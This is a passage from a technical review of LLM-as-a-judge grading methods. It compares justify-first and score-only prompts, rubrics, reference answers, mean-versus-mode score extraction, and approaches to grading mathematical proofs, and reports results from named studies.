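The interaction between the justification and the rubric is the amount by which removing the rubric changes the effect of the justification. If $r_J$ and $r_S$ are the correlations for justify-first and score-only,

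$$I = (r_J - r_S)_{\text{no rubric}} - (r_J - r_S)_{\text{rubric}}$$

With a reference answer in the prompt, the difference is 0.021 − 0.002 = 0.019. Without one, it is 0.065 − (−0.003) = 0.068. A justification helped more without a rubric in both cases, but the difference was over three times as large when there was no reference answer either. Either a rubric or a reference answer seems to give the grader much of what it would otherwise have to work out in its justification.

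Asking for reasons first helped less than half as much as adding either a reference answer or the rubric. The score-only prompt had a correlation of 0.422. Asking for reasons first raised it by 0.065, adding a reference answer by 0.148, and adding the rubric by 0.219. For someone with limited time to work on a grading prompt, the rubric is probably the best place to use it.

Llama depended on the prompt's contents even more than GPT-4o did. Its justify-first correlation fell by 0.295, from 0.641 with both aids to 0.346 with neither, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.179. A weaker grader might also gain more from writing its reasons first, but this can't be checked without a score-only version for Llama.

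Yamauchi and colleagues report no average scores, so their figures don't show whether justification made GPT-4o a harsher or more generous grader. Either shift could have occurred without changing the correlations.

### Consistency between runs

For consistency, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs. The results for GPT-4o follow a less tidy pattern:

| The prompt contains | BIGGEN-Bench, score-only | BIGGEN-Bench, justify-first | Change | EvalBiasBench, score-only | EvalBiasBench, justify-first | Change |
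|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.912 | 0.908 | −0.004 | 0.855 | 0.865 | +0.010 |
| Rubric only | 0.910 | 0.921 | +0.011 | 0.647 | 0.869 | +0.222 |
| Reference answer only | 0.818 | 0.909 | +0.091 | 0.856 | 0.839 | −0.017 |
| Neither | 0.833 | 0.896 | +0.063 | 0.650 | 0.811 | +0.161 |

On BIGGEN-Bench, the justification made up for a missing rubric. The interaction between justification and rubric was 0.095 with a reference answer and 0.052 without one. On EvalBiasBench, the rubric hardly affected the score-only grader, and the justification made up for a missing reference answer. The interaction there was −0.027 with a reference answer and −0.061 without one.

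The largest gain from adding a justification, on either measure, was in alpha on EvalBiasBench, which rose from 0.647 to 0.869 when the grader had a rubric but no reference answer. Disagreement between runs fell from about 35% to about 13% of what random pairing would produce. The design of the items may explain this, because a bad answer can look fine until the grader works out what the instruction requires. A reference answer makes that clear, and writing a justification may let the model work it out on most runs, while a grader with neither has to guess. But alpha also rises if a grader just scores good and bad answers further apart, and the paper doesn't report the spread of scores.

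Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that a justification adds little once the prompt has well-defined score descriptions. Their conclusion holds for agreement on BIGGEN-Bench but not for consistency on EvalBiasBench, where adding a justification raised alpha by 0.222 even with the rubric in the prompt.

High consistency also did not mean that a prompt was good. Removing the rubric but keeping the reference answer changed justify-first GPT-4o's alpha on BIGGEN-Bench only from 0.908 to 0.909, but lowered its correlation with human scores by 0.075. Llama's alpha went from 0.806 to 0.807, and its correlation fell by 0.086. A developer who checked only whether repeated scores matched would have seen no reason to keep the rubric.

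### Describing only the lowest and highest scores

Yamauchi and colleagues also tried deleting some of the score descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, slightly above describing all five. Consistency stayed high throughout. They suggest reconsidering whether the middle descriptions are needed.

This result is useful to anyone who finds it hard to describe how a 2 differs from a 3. A first draft of a prompt could describe only full marks and failure and leave the middle scores to the model. But there are reasons not to remove the middle bands from an exam rubric on this evidence.

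A correlation can stay high even when all the middling answers get a score one point too high. Pass marks are usually near the middle, where such an error changes results. BIGGEN-Bench's descriptions are also written for individual items, so the two that remain, for the lowest and highest scores, still give a lot of detail about what a good or bad answer to that question contains. The same two descriptions in a general-purpose rubric would give much less. A five-point scale also leaves only three scores to fill in, while a scale from 0 to 100 leaves many more.

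### One run or an average of five

The experiment also compared the average of five varied runs with a single run in which the model always picks the most likely token. For GPT-4o on BIGGEN-Bench, the correlations were:

| The prompt contains | Score-only, one run | Score-only, average of five | Justify-first, one run | Justify-first, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.636 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.666 |
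| Rubric only | 0.612 | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.507 | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 | 0.422 | 0.466 | 0.487 |

Averaging gave a higher correlation than a single run in all eight comparisons here and in all four for Llama, by between 0.020 and 0.073. It also did better than taking the median or the most common score every time, probably because an average can fall between whole scores, such as 4.5. With a reference answer and no rubric, those other two methods gave Llama a slightly lower correlation than the single run did (0.520 and 0.519, against 0.524). So the benefit comes mainly from averaging, and randomness alone is not enough.

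Kim and colleagues had found a similar gain on the same benchmark for Prometheus-2-BGB, an open model trained to grade. Its average correlation with human scores rose from 0.577 with one sample to 0.607 with three, and stayed at 0.607 with five, so three samples may be enough.

The single runs show the same interaction as the averages, but more strongly. With a reference answer and no rubric, the gain from justification was 0.064 in a single run and 0.021 after averaging. With neither a reference answer nor a rubric, the gain was 0.088 in a single run and 0.065 after averaging. Wu and colleagues had found the reverse for Claude 3 Sonnet on SummEval, where justifying first did better only after averaging. Averaging more runs evidently doesn't favour either kind of prompt in general.

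Five score-only runs usually produce far less text than one page of detailed feedback, although the model has to process the prompt five times. With a full rubric and reference answer, the five score-only runs did better than one justified run (0.664 to 0.635). With only a reference answer, they scored about the same (0.570 to 0.571). With neither, the single justified run did better (0.466 to 0.422). Yamauchi and colleagues recommend averaged score-only grading when the rubric is good, and their results support this as long as nobody needs to read the reasons.

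### How far to trust the numbers

Yamauchi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the changes they report. Three responses to each of 765 items make at most 2,295 texts, and a Pearson correlation of the size in these tables would then have a standard error of roughly 0.01 to 0.02. The error of a difference between two prompts is probably smaller, because both are applied to the same texts. But three responses to the same item share a rubric and carry less information than three unrelated texts, which raises the error. The gain of 0.065 is therefore probably real, the change of 0.021 could easily be noise, and the change of 0.002 is indistinguishable from zero. EvalBiasBench has at most 160 answers, so small changes in alpha there mean little.

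The rubrics for EvalBiasBench are a further weakness. GPT-4o wrote them and then graded with them, and they were designed to penalise the bad answers in the set. Few people writing a prompt for new work know in advance which answers are bad. Yamauchi and colleagues contrast these rubrics with those in BIGGEN-Bench, which they treat as human-written, but Kim and colleagues wrote only about half of the BIGGEN-Bench items by hand. GPT-4 generated the rest from those examples, and people checked the results.

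All of the data was in English, and Yamauchi and colleagues list this as a limitation too.

### Newer graders with and without a rubric

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, making six graders in all. They graded answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. Removing the criteria and score levels but keeping the official answer barely changed the agreement among the graders (ICC 0.880 before, 0.888 after). Removing the official answer as well lowered the ICC to 0.628 and raised scores by an average of 7.4% of full marks. Reasoning effort then affected the scores, though it had made almost no difference with the full rubric.

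Reasoning thus mattered most when the prompt gave the least information about the right answer, as in the 2025 experiment, though Lin varied the models' own reasoning and not a requested justification. The two studies seem to disagree about the rubric, but they measured different things. Lin found the rubric redundant when the prompt included an official answer, while Yamauchi and colleagues found that it mattered more than the reference answer. Lin had no human graders and measured only whether the models agreed with each other. The nearest equivalent in the 2025 experiment is consistency between justify-first runs, and removing the rubric did not reduce that either. It reduced only agreement with human scores, which Lin's design could not measure.

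Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, did have human ratings, for about 500 sentences on sentiment and about 500 on toxicity. They tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Their longest prompt described every value on the scale, but it also added scoring principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples, so the effect of the descriptions alone is unknown. Compared with a minimal prompt, it raised agreement on toxicity from an alpha of 0.910 to 0.941 but made no real difference on sentiment, where alpha was between 0.963 and 0.964 for every prompt. People also agreed with each other less about toxicity, which suggests that a detailed prompt helps more when the standard is open to dispute.

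In a separate task, the same models marked answers to hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. Lower reasoning effort changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. Detailed prompts made them stricter. Accuracy was about the same with the minimal prompt and the longest one, but wrongly accepted answers fell from 81.3% of mistakes with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the longest.

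### Reasoning and a rubric when choosing between two answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies for reducing bias in graders, including step-by-step reasoning, a rubric, and a combination of the two. The task was to choose the better of two answers or declare a tie, not to score a single answer. The combination also ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched human verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

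| Grader | Baseline | Swap only | Rubric only | Reasoning only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

Claude gained 7.3 points from reasoning (the figures in the table are rounded) and 11.5 from the combination. No strategy produced a significant gain for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The baseline prompt already asked for reasoning with the verdict, so the "reasoning only" column shows the effect of requiring a more explicit analysis first. Soumik doesn't report results for reasoning and a rubric without the swap, so the results can't show whether a rubric makes reasoning less useful.

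Much of Claude's gain may also be specific to choosing between answers. At baseline it declared 98 ties, close to the 97 in the human labels, but evidently often on the wrong pairs. With step-by-step reasoning it declared only 14 ties and agreed with people more often overall. A grader that scores one answer at a time doesn't declare ties, so it can't improve by declaring fewer of them.

The combination did worse on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal. Reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, but the combination raised it only to 78.0% and lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. The swap partly explains these results, since every pair has a clear winner and a tie is always wrong. But the rubric alone also lowered Llama's accuracy by eight points. It listed five general qualities, such as clarity and completeness, and an appealing wrong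 answer may well score higher on these than a plain correct one.

Kim and colleagues also found that more detailed criteria can be worse if they fit the task poorly. On BIGGEN-Bench, criteria written for each item gave the best agreement with people. A set of twelve more specialised criteria from an earlier benchmark did worse than MT-Bench's short list of general qualities.

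## What justification does to the spread of possible scores

In several of these experiments, averaging repeated runs changed how much a justification helped. The explanation starts with how a model picks a score. Before printing it, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, including each possible score. At a temperature of zero, it prints the most likely score, called the mode, while at higher temperatures it draws one at random according to these probabilities. Either way, most grading programs keep only the printed score and discard the rest of the distribution.

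### Two texts with the same printed score

Suppose a grader gives these probabilities to two texts on a ten-point scale:

| Text | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 |

If the grader prints the most likely score for each text, A and B tie at 7. B has the higher mean when each score is weighted by its probability, as in G-Eval. Drawing one score at random for each text is a poor substitute for comparing means, because it puts B ahead only 43% of the time, with A ahead 22% of the time and a tie 35% of the time.

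The better choice depends on whether the goal is to match the human score exactly or to keep the average squared error low. If the probabilities matched the chances of each human score, printing 7 for text B would be exactly right half the time, more often than any other score, with an average squared error of 0.50. Printing 7.3 would never be exactly right, but it would have the lowest possible average squared error, 0.41.

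### What one justification hides

In a justify-first prompt, the model could write many different justifications, and each leads to its own distribution of scores. With *x* for the prompt and the text, *r* for the justification and *s* for the score, the overall probability of a score is

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, r)$$

In a single run, the model writes one justification *r*. A program that then reads the score probabilities gets *p*(*s* | *x*, *r*) for that justification only.

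Take the physics answer from the beginning, and suppose that the justification notices a wrong unit in half of all runs. When it does, the model gives a 6 with probability 0.9 and a 7 with probability 0.1. When it doesn't, the model gives an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 7 with probability 0.1. Over all runs the probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The variance splits into two parts:

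$$\underbrace{\text{Var}(s \mid x)}_{0.90} = \underbrace{E_r[\text{Var}(s \mid x, r)]}_{0.09} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_r(E[s \mid x, r])}_{0.81}$$

One part of the spread in scores remains after the model has written a justification, and the other comes from disagreement between justifications. Within any one run, the score appears 90% certain, but the next run has about an even chance of following the other line of reasoning and giving a score about two points away.

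The first part can't exceed the total, so writing a justification narrows the spread on average, though a particular justification might widen it by raising a doubt. But the formula only compares the spread before and after the justification is written, under the same justify-first prompt. A score-only prompt is a different *x* with its own distribution, so only an experiment can show which prompt leaves a wider spread.

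A narrow spread is also weak evidence that the score is right. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) followed a model's uncertainty as it worked through maths problems, and found that it fell in a similar way whether the answer turned out right or wrong. (The two curves did separate in places, enough to help predict which answers were correct.)

### Mean against mode, with and without reasons

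*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared grading with and without a short explanation first, using either the most likely score or the mean in each case. The graders were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one of which, Prometheus-2-7B, was trained to grade. The prompts listed general qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, but didn't describe the scores.

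The test used 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters all agreed. In the one-answer setting, the model scored each answer separately from 1 to 9. The model earned one point for ranking the better answer higher and half a point for a tie. The table gives the accuracies as percentages.

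| Grader | Benchmark | Mode, justify-first | Mode, score-only | Mean, justify-first | Mean, score-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 81.9 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 74.9 | 71.9 | 78.7 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | RewardBench | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
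| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 59.5 | 66.2 | 62.6 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | RewardBench | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | MT-Bench | 72.5 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 81.6 |

On RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the score was the mean of the distribution, but by only 1.4 points when it was the mode. For Llama on MT-Bench, including the explanation raised accuracy by 3.0 points with the mode but lowered it by 2.8 points with the mean. The explanation made little difference for GPT-4o with either method, so the large losses come from the small graders.

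The explanation narrowed the spread of possible scores. Converted to points on the nine-point scale, GPT-4o's average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from about 0.8 without an explanation to 0.3 with one, and Llama's fell from about 0.8 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues argue that this narrowing discards information that the mean could have reflected.

However, they measured the spread after a single explanation, in which the model always picked the most likely token. In the formula, this covers the spread within one justification but not the disagreement between justifications. They did not test averages over several justified runs, as Yamauchi and colleagues did.

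Most of the mean's advantage over the mode (the most likely score) came from breaking ties. On RewardBench, without an explanation, GPT-4o's modes tied in 17% of pairs and Llama's in 35%. The mean picked the better answer in 72% and 69% of those ties, and on the other pairs it was about as accurate as the mode. With an explanation there were fewer ties (13% and 27%), but the mean was right in only 64% and 60% of them. This fits the idea that a sharper distribution contains less information for breaking ties.

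A school that has to report whole marks can still round the mean. In the score-only results, the rounded mean did better than the mode in three of four cases, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, and slightly worse in the fourth.

In two other settings, Wang and colleagues gave the model both answers at once, in both orders. In one, the model scored both answers, and in the other it only judged which was better. Across all settings, the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. Leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used scores and the mean.

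When the task was to pick the better of two answers, however, the explanation helped all three small graders. The gain was especially large for Prometheus on MT-Bench, where accuracy was 75.4% with the explanation and 33.4% without it. The explanation also narrowed Llama's spread on this task, so narrowing is not harmful in itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers takes more work than a small model can do without writing anything down, and that the benefit of writing outweighs the lost information.

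The spread seems to carry a little information about how contentious a text is. In the one-answer setting on MT-Bench, its correlation with disagreement among human raters was between 0.14 and 0.24 for GPT-4o and Llama. All the accuracy results concern which of two answers is better, so they don't show whether a justification moves scores closer to the scores humans give.

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) compared the mean and the mode across six newer or similar small graders and five numerical ranges, and the mean did better in most usable runs. They point out that two graders can both print a 4 even when one is nearly certain and the other is split between 3, 4 and 5. They want studies to report the extraction method as well as the score range, because the choice of method changes the result.

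### Unstable scores near the top of the scale

Scores still vary between repeated gradings when the prompt describes every score, which Wang and colleagues' prompts did not. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 12 graders a justify-first prompt with a description of each score, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The graders scored responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. Even the most consistent graders, Qwen2.5 and Selene-1 (each with about 70 billion parameters), gave their own most common score only 70 to 80% of the time. The least consistent did so 40 to 50% of the time.

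*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that noise made up 44.7% of the variance in single-answer scores when a grader assessed the same questions repeatedly.

Scores also clustered near the top in Girrbach and colleagues' test. Each prompt came with a preferred and a rejected response, and on the ten-point scale Qwen2.5 and Selene-1 gave even the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. These averages suggest score inflation but don't establish it, because the test had no human scores for comparison and a rejected response may still be good. The clustering did produce ties. The table shows how often two of the graders agreed with GPT-4's preferences. The last two columns follow by subtraction from the agreement rates in the paper.

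| Grader | Scale | Right order (%) | Tie (%) | Wrong order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

With ten described scores instead of five, both graders tied less often. Llama put most of the newly separated pairs in the right order. InternLM's right answers rose by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by 17.8, which is no better than breaking the ties with a coin. So a low tie rate is not enough to show that a grader can tell texts apart. (The ten-point prompt printed in the paper still asks for a whole number between 1 and 5. The graders evidently went above 5, but if the test used this wording, it may have added to the noise.)

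Girrbach and colleagues then tried the probability-weighted mean, which gives the same input the same score on every run. It also raised the average accuracy on pairs from 0.74 to 0.80 for Phi-4, from 0.76 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 0.78 to 0.82 for Selene-1. On benchmarks with a reference score for each response, the average correlations barely changed. As in Wang and colleagues' results, the mean mostly helped to tell the two responses in a pair apart.

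However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the mean. The weighted version used a score-only prompt with a 0 to 10 range and described only the lowest and highest scores. The baseline prompt required feedback before the score and described every score. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gain.

The weighted mean failed badly for some graders. Qwen3 32B's accuracy on pairs fell from 0.75 to 0.57, and Qwen3 14B's scores had a negative rank correlation (−0.15) with reference rankings from GPT-5-Mini. Girrbach and colleagues blame poorly calibrated probabilities, but the cause may be simpler. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B wrote scores one digit at a time, so a program that read only the first token would record an 85 as an 8. If the Qwen3 graders wrote a 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, the formula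 would have counted the responses they scored highest among the worst. Anyone who uses the mean should check for this first or choose a range with only single digits, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Training a grader to do both

If reasoning sharpens the distribution and the mean needs a broad one, the two might seem incompatible. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, combined them through training. (Chiang and Lee also ran the 2023 experiment on the order of score and reasons.) Ordinary training treats a score as just another token. If the right score is 1, it penalises probability on 5 no more than probability on 2. TRACT adds a penalty for numerical distance. The model writes a justification *r*, and the program takes $\hat{s}$, the mean of the scores that could follow it. Training then minimises

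$$(\hat{s} - s^*)^2 - \log p(r, s^* \mid x)$$

where *s*\* is the correct score. The first term rewards a mean close to the correct score, and the second teaches the model to write the justification and the score.

Training has two stages. The model first learns from justifications written by GPT-4. It then writes its own justifications for the same texts, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on those. The second stage matters because the model has to rely on its own justifications when it grades. After the first stage, the typical error on the training texts was 0.12 points when the model read GPT-4's justification and 0.63 when it read its own.

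These are the average Pearson correlations with reference scores on four test sets, for graders trained from Mistral-7B:

| Training | Justification first | Score used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | Printed | 0.488 |
| Ordinary | Yes | Printed | 0.557 |
| Squared error | No | Mean | 0.623 |
| TRACT, first stage only | Yes | Mean | 0.556 |
| TRACT, both stages | Yes | Mean | 0.650 |

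TRACT beat the best grader without a justification by 0.027, so reasoning can be combined effectively with taking the mean of the score distribution. But with only the first stage of training, the grader did worse than one that wrote no justification. About two-thirds of TRACT's lead came from one test set of 320 responses. The training data, including the scores, came from GPT-4, so the model was learning to grade like GPT-4 rather than like people.

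One ablation gives a cleaner comparison of the mean and the printed score. With ordinary training on the model's own justifications, the correlation was 0.521 for the printed score and 0.617 for the mean. Averaging over up to five justifications helped the ordinary grader but added almost nothing to TRACT, which suggests that disagreement between TRACT's justifications did little harm. Prompting alone can't produce this result, so TRACT is evidence only about trained graders.

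### When the spread is usable

The effect on the spread matters only to someone who can read the token probabilities or pay for repeated calls. Some commercial services don't provide the probabilities, and others provide only some of them. OpenAI's interface gave Wang and colleagues probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. That is enough for a nine-point scale, but on a scale of 1 to 99 those tokens accounted for only about 90% of GPT-4o's probability when it gave no explanation.

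Averaging the scores from repeated calls is another way to estimate the mean, but it takes more calls. For texts A and B above, it would take about 45 score-only calls per text before the difference of 0.3 was twice its standard error, whereas one call per text is enough with token probabilities.

Justify-first prompts need repeated calls even when the probabilities are available, because one call covers only one justification. In the physics example, using the mean from each run instead of the printed score would reduce the variance between runs only from 0.90 to 0.81, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from sampling more justifications.

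Yes-or-no graders have the same problem to a greater degree, since any two printed "yes" verdicts tie. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) therefore uses the probability of "yes" as its baseline score. The printed answer is usually enough for a single verdict on a clear case. The probabilities are most useful for ranking texts of similar quality or finding borderline cases to send to a person.

Using the mean score or adding more runs won't correct a grader that always gives scores that are too high, or make different graders agree. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores for the same text varied two to four times as much between three graders as between ten runs of one grader.

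## Grading mathematical proofs and using models that already reason

In a 2026 study of mathematics grading, letting models reason freely often made their scores less consistent and did little to improve their agreement with human graders. This is surprising, because one false step can invalidate a proof that otherwise reads well, and writing out reasons should be especially helpful for following the argument and finding that step. Constraining the reasoning worked better, and comparing the student's solution with a reference was the most dependable method.

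### Free and structured reasoning about proofs

*Rethinking LLM Judges* tested five graders on two sets of human-graded solutions to competition mathematics problems. The first, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading, is a grading counterpart to *Putnam-AXIOM*, a benchmark of 522 problems from the Putnam competition for university students. The second, IMO-GradingBench, contains solutions to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

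Free reasoning prompts, which ask the model to think step by step without specifying what to reason about, often lowered consistency and had no significant effect on agreement with human grades. Agreement was often better when the prompt constrained what the model reasoned about (structured reasoning) than when it requested no reasoning. This pattern was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

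The loss of consistency is easy to explain, since a long proof has many steps that two runs can judge differently, such as a lemma that one accepts and the other rejects. A fixed structure leaves fewer such steps. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is more surprising, since that model reasons even when not asked to. Perhaps the structure directs its reasoning toward grading the student's attempt, when it might otherwise spend its effort on solving a hard problem itself.

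*RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses a structured prompt to grade real students' work. The model checks the student's steps against the rubric, identifies correct and incorrect reasoning, then adds up the marks. Even with this prompt, the graders, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, didn't fully agree with human scores. Where scores differed by two points or more, a classifier and then human experts sorted the causes into error severity, process norms, logical rigour and insight recognition. At least the first two sound like disagreements about the marking standard, which a grader can't discover by reasoning harder about the proof.

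### Comparing the solution with a reference

The most dependable strategy in *Rethinking LLM Judges* was comparative prompting, in which the model explicitly compares the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. Its correlation with human grades was among the top three on all five models and the highest on three. Simpler methods consistently did better than more elaborate ones such as G-Eval, Chain-of-Verification (the model writes questions to check its own draft) and debate between several copies of a model.

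A reference solution helps with general tasks too, as the 2025 experiment with BIGGEN-Bench showed, but it helps more with proofs. The grader can find where the student's argument diverges from the reference and check whether it still holds, rather than having to work out what a complete proof needs before it can spot a gap.

A model given a sample solution may mark down a correct proof that takes a different approach. The grading prompt in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) includes two warnings, the second in capitals, that a student's solution need not match the sample.

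*Mixture of Graders* compared 13 strategies on IMO-GradingBench and on 1,000 solutions to 500 Putnam problems. Comparative prompting was again the best single choice on average, but in hindsight a different strategy was best for 76% of problems. That is only weak evidence against using comparative prompting as the default. If all 13 strategies were equally good and differed only by luck, a strategy other than the default would be best for 12 out of 13 problems, or 92% (ignoring ties).

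Better evidence comes from a small model that *Mixture of Graders* trained to pick a strategy using only the problem and the reference answer. It beat the best fixed strategy for every open-weight grader and cut the mean squared error by up to 27.8%. A version trained on solutions by the language model Qwen also beat the best fixed strategy on solutions by another model, Mistral. So different problems seem to suit different strategies, and the choice of strategy carries over to a new solver, at least when both solvers are language models.

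Proof graders have the most trouble with partial credit. *RefGrader* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably flag incorrect solutions in a single step but struggled to decide how many marks a flawed one deserved. To address this, it used multi-step workflows that first derive a rubric for each problem from reference solutions. This need not contradict the poor results for multi-step methods in *Rethinking LLM Judges*, because a rubric derived from a reference gives the grader information about what a good solution contains, while debate gives it more of its own text.

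In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues used 435 model-written proofs, which experts had scored from 0 to 7, to search for the best combination of model, prompt and supporting material for grading. Their final grader combined the reasoning model o3 with reference solutions, marking schemes and a simple ensemble. The experts also used marking schemes, because Ma and colleagues considered partial credit "highly subjective and inconsistent" without them.

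Some agreement figures hide this difficulty. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) measures the accuracy of proof graders after merging scores of 1 to 3 into one label and 4 to 6 into another. A grader that gives a 4 where the human gave a 6 therefore counts as correct, despite the two-point difference.

### Three kinds of written reasons

Developers train models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3 to write reasoning before their visible answer. This reasoning is often hidden from the user. A requested justification is part of the visible answer, and the prompt determines whether it comes before or after the score. Other explanations, such as a summary of the hidden reasoning or a page of feedback for the student, are written after the model has settled on a score.

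All three can read alike, and a single system can contain more than one. In the grading system from the proof-based course, two copies of o3-mini each assign a grade and then write feedback in response to a separate prompt, so the feedback can't have influenced that grade. But a third copy chooses the best grade and feedback, so well-written feedback could still affect which grade the student gets.

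Built-in reasoning also changes the argument about order. Write *t* for the built-in reasoning, and as before *x* for the prompt and the student's text, *r* for the requested justification and *s* for the score. Then

$$\text{justify-first: } P(t, r, s \mid x) = P(t \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, t)\,P(s \mid x, t, r)$$

$$\text{score-first: } P(t, s, r \mid x) = P(t \mid x)\,P(s \mid x, t)\,P(r \mid x, t, s)$$

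The score can depend on *t* in both cases. If the model settles on a 6 in its hidden reasoning, a justification written before the score may only restate that decision. Moving the justification should then matter less than it did for GPT-3.5, which had no hidden reasoning.

### Switching built-in reasoning on and off

Some models let the user turn built-in reasoning off, which makes a fairly clean experiment possible. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small Qwen 3 models, using the same prompt content in both modes. The graders chose the better of two answers from RewardBench and saw each pair in both orders. These are the accuracies for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, as percentages:

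| Setup | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| No built-in reasoning, with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| No built-in reasoning, with a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Built-in reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Reasoning added about 19 points on hard chat and on reasoning problems, but only one on ordinary chat, where the model was already nearly always right. When the two answers were swapped, the verdict stayed the same in 91.3% of cases with reasoning and 83.4% without it. Reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation.

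The exception was safety, where the rubric beat built-in reasoning by almost eight points. The safety rubrics specified when a refusal is right and which partial refusals to penalise. The main results include built-in reasoning only with the plain prompt, so they don't show whether combining it with a rubric would work better than either alone.

Very small models gained less. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored below 50%, the rate expected from random guessing, on hard chat and safety in both modes.

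The results for larger commercial models are less favourable. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had graders check responses against lists of requirements, such as avoiding the letter "e", and label each requirement as met, partly met or not met. They ran four models with reasoning on and off. The table shows macro F1, which weights the three labels equally, and the percentage of requirements whose label changed at least once in five runs at a temperature of 1.

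| Grader | Macro F1, off | Macro F1, on | Labels that changed, off (%) | Labels that changed, on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.592 | 0.616 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.637 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.585 | 0.603 | 2.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.518 | 0.569 | 7.4 | 14.8 |

All four graders became a little more accurate by this measure, but three became less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its labels almost five times as often. This resembles the result for free reasoning about proofs, except that accuracy improved here.

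However, the accuracy gains depend on few cases. Of the 653 requirements, only 65 were not met and 33 were partly met, yet those two labels account for two-thirds of macro F1. Plain accuracy would be a worse measure, since a grader that always answered "met" would be right 85% of the time and beat most of the graders in the test.

### Removing the explanation from the prompt

A different experiment, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), varied the requested explanation. The paper introduced SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. A grader compares every pair of answers to a question twice, once in each order. Without using human labels, SAGE measures how often the verdict fails to reverse when the order is swapped, and how many verdicts would have to change to give a coherent ranking.

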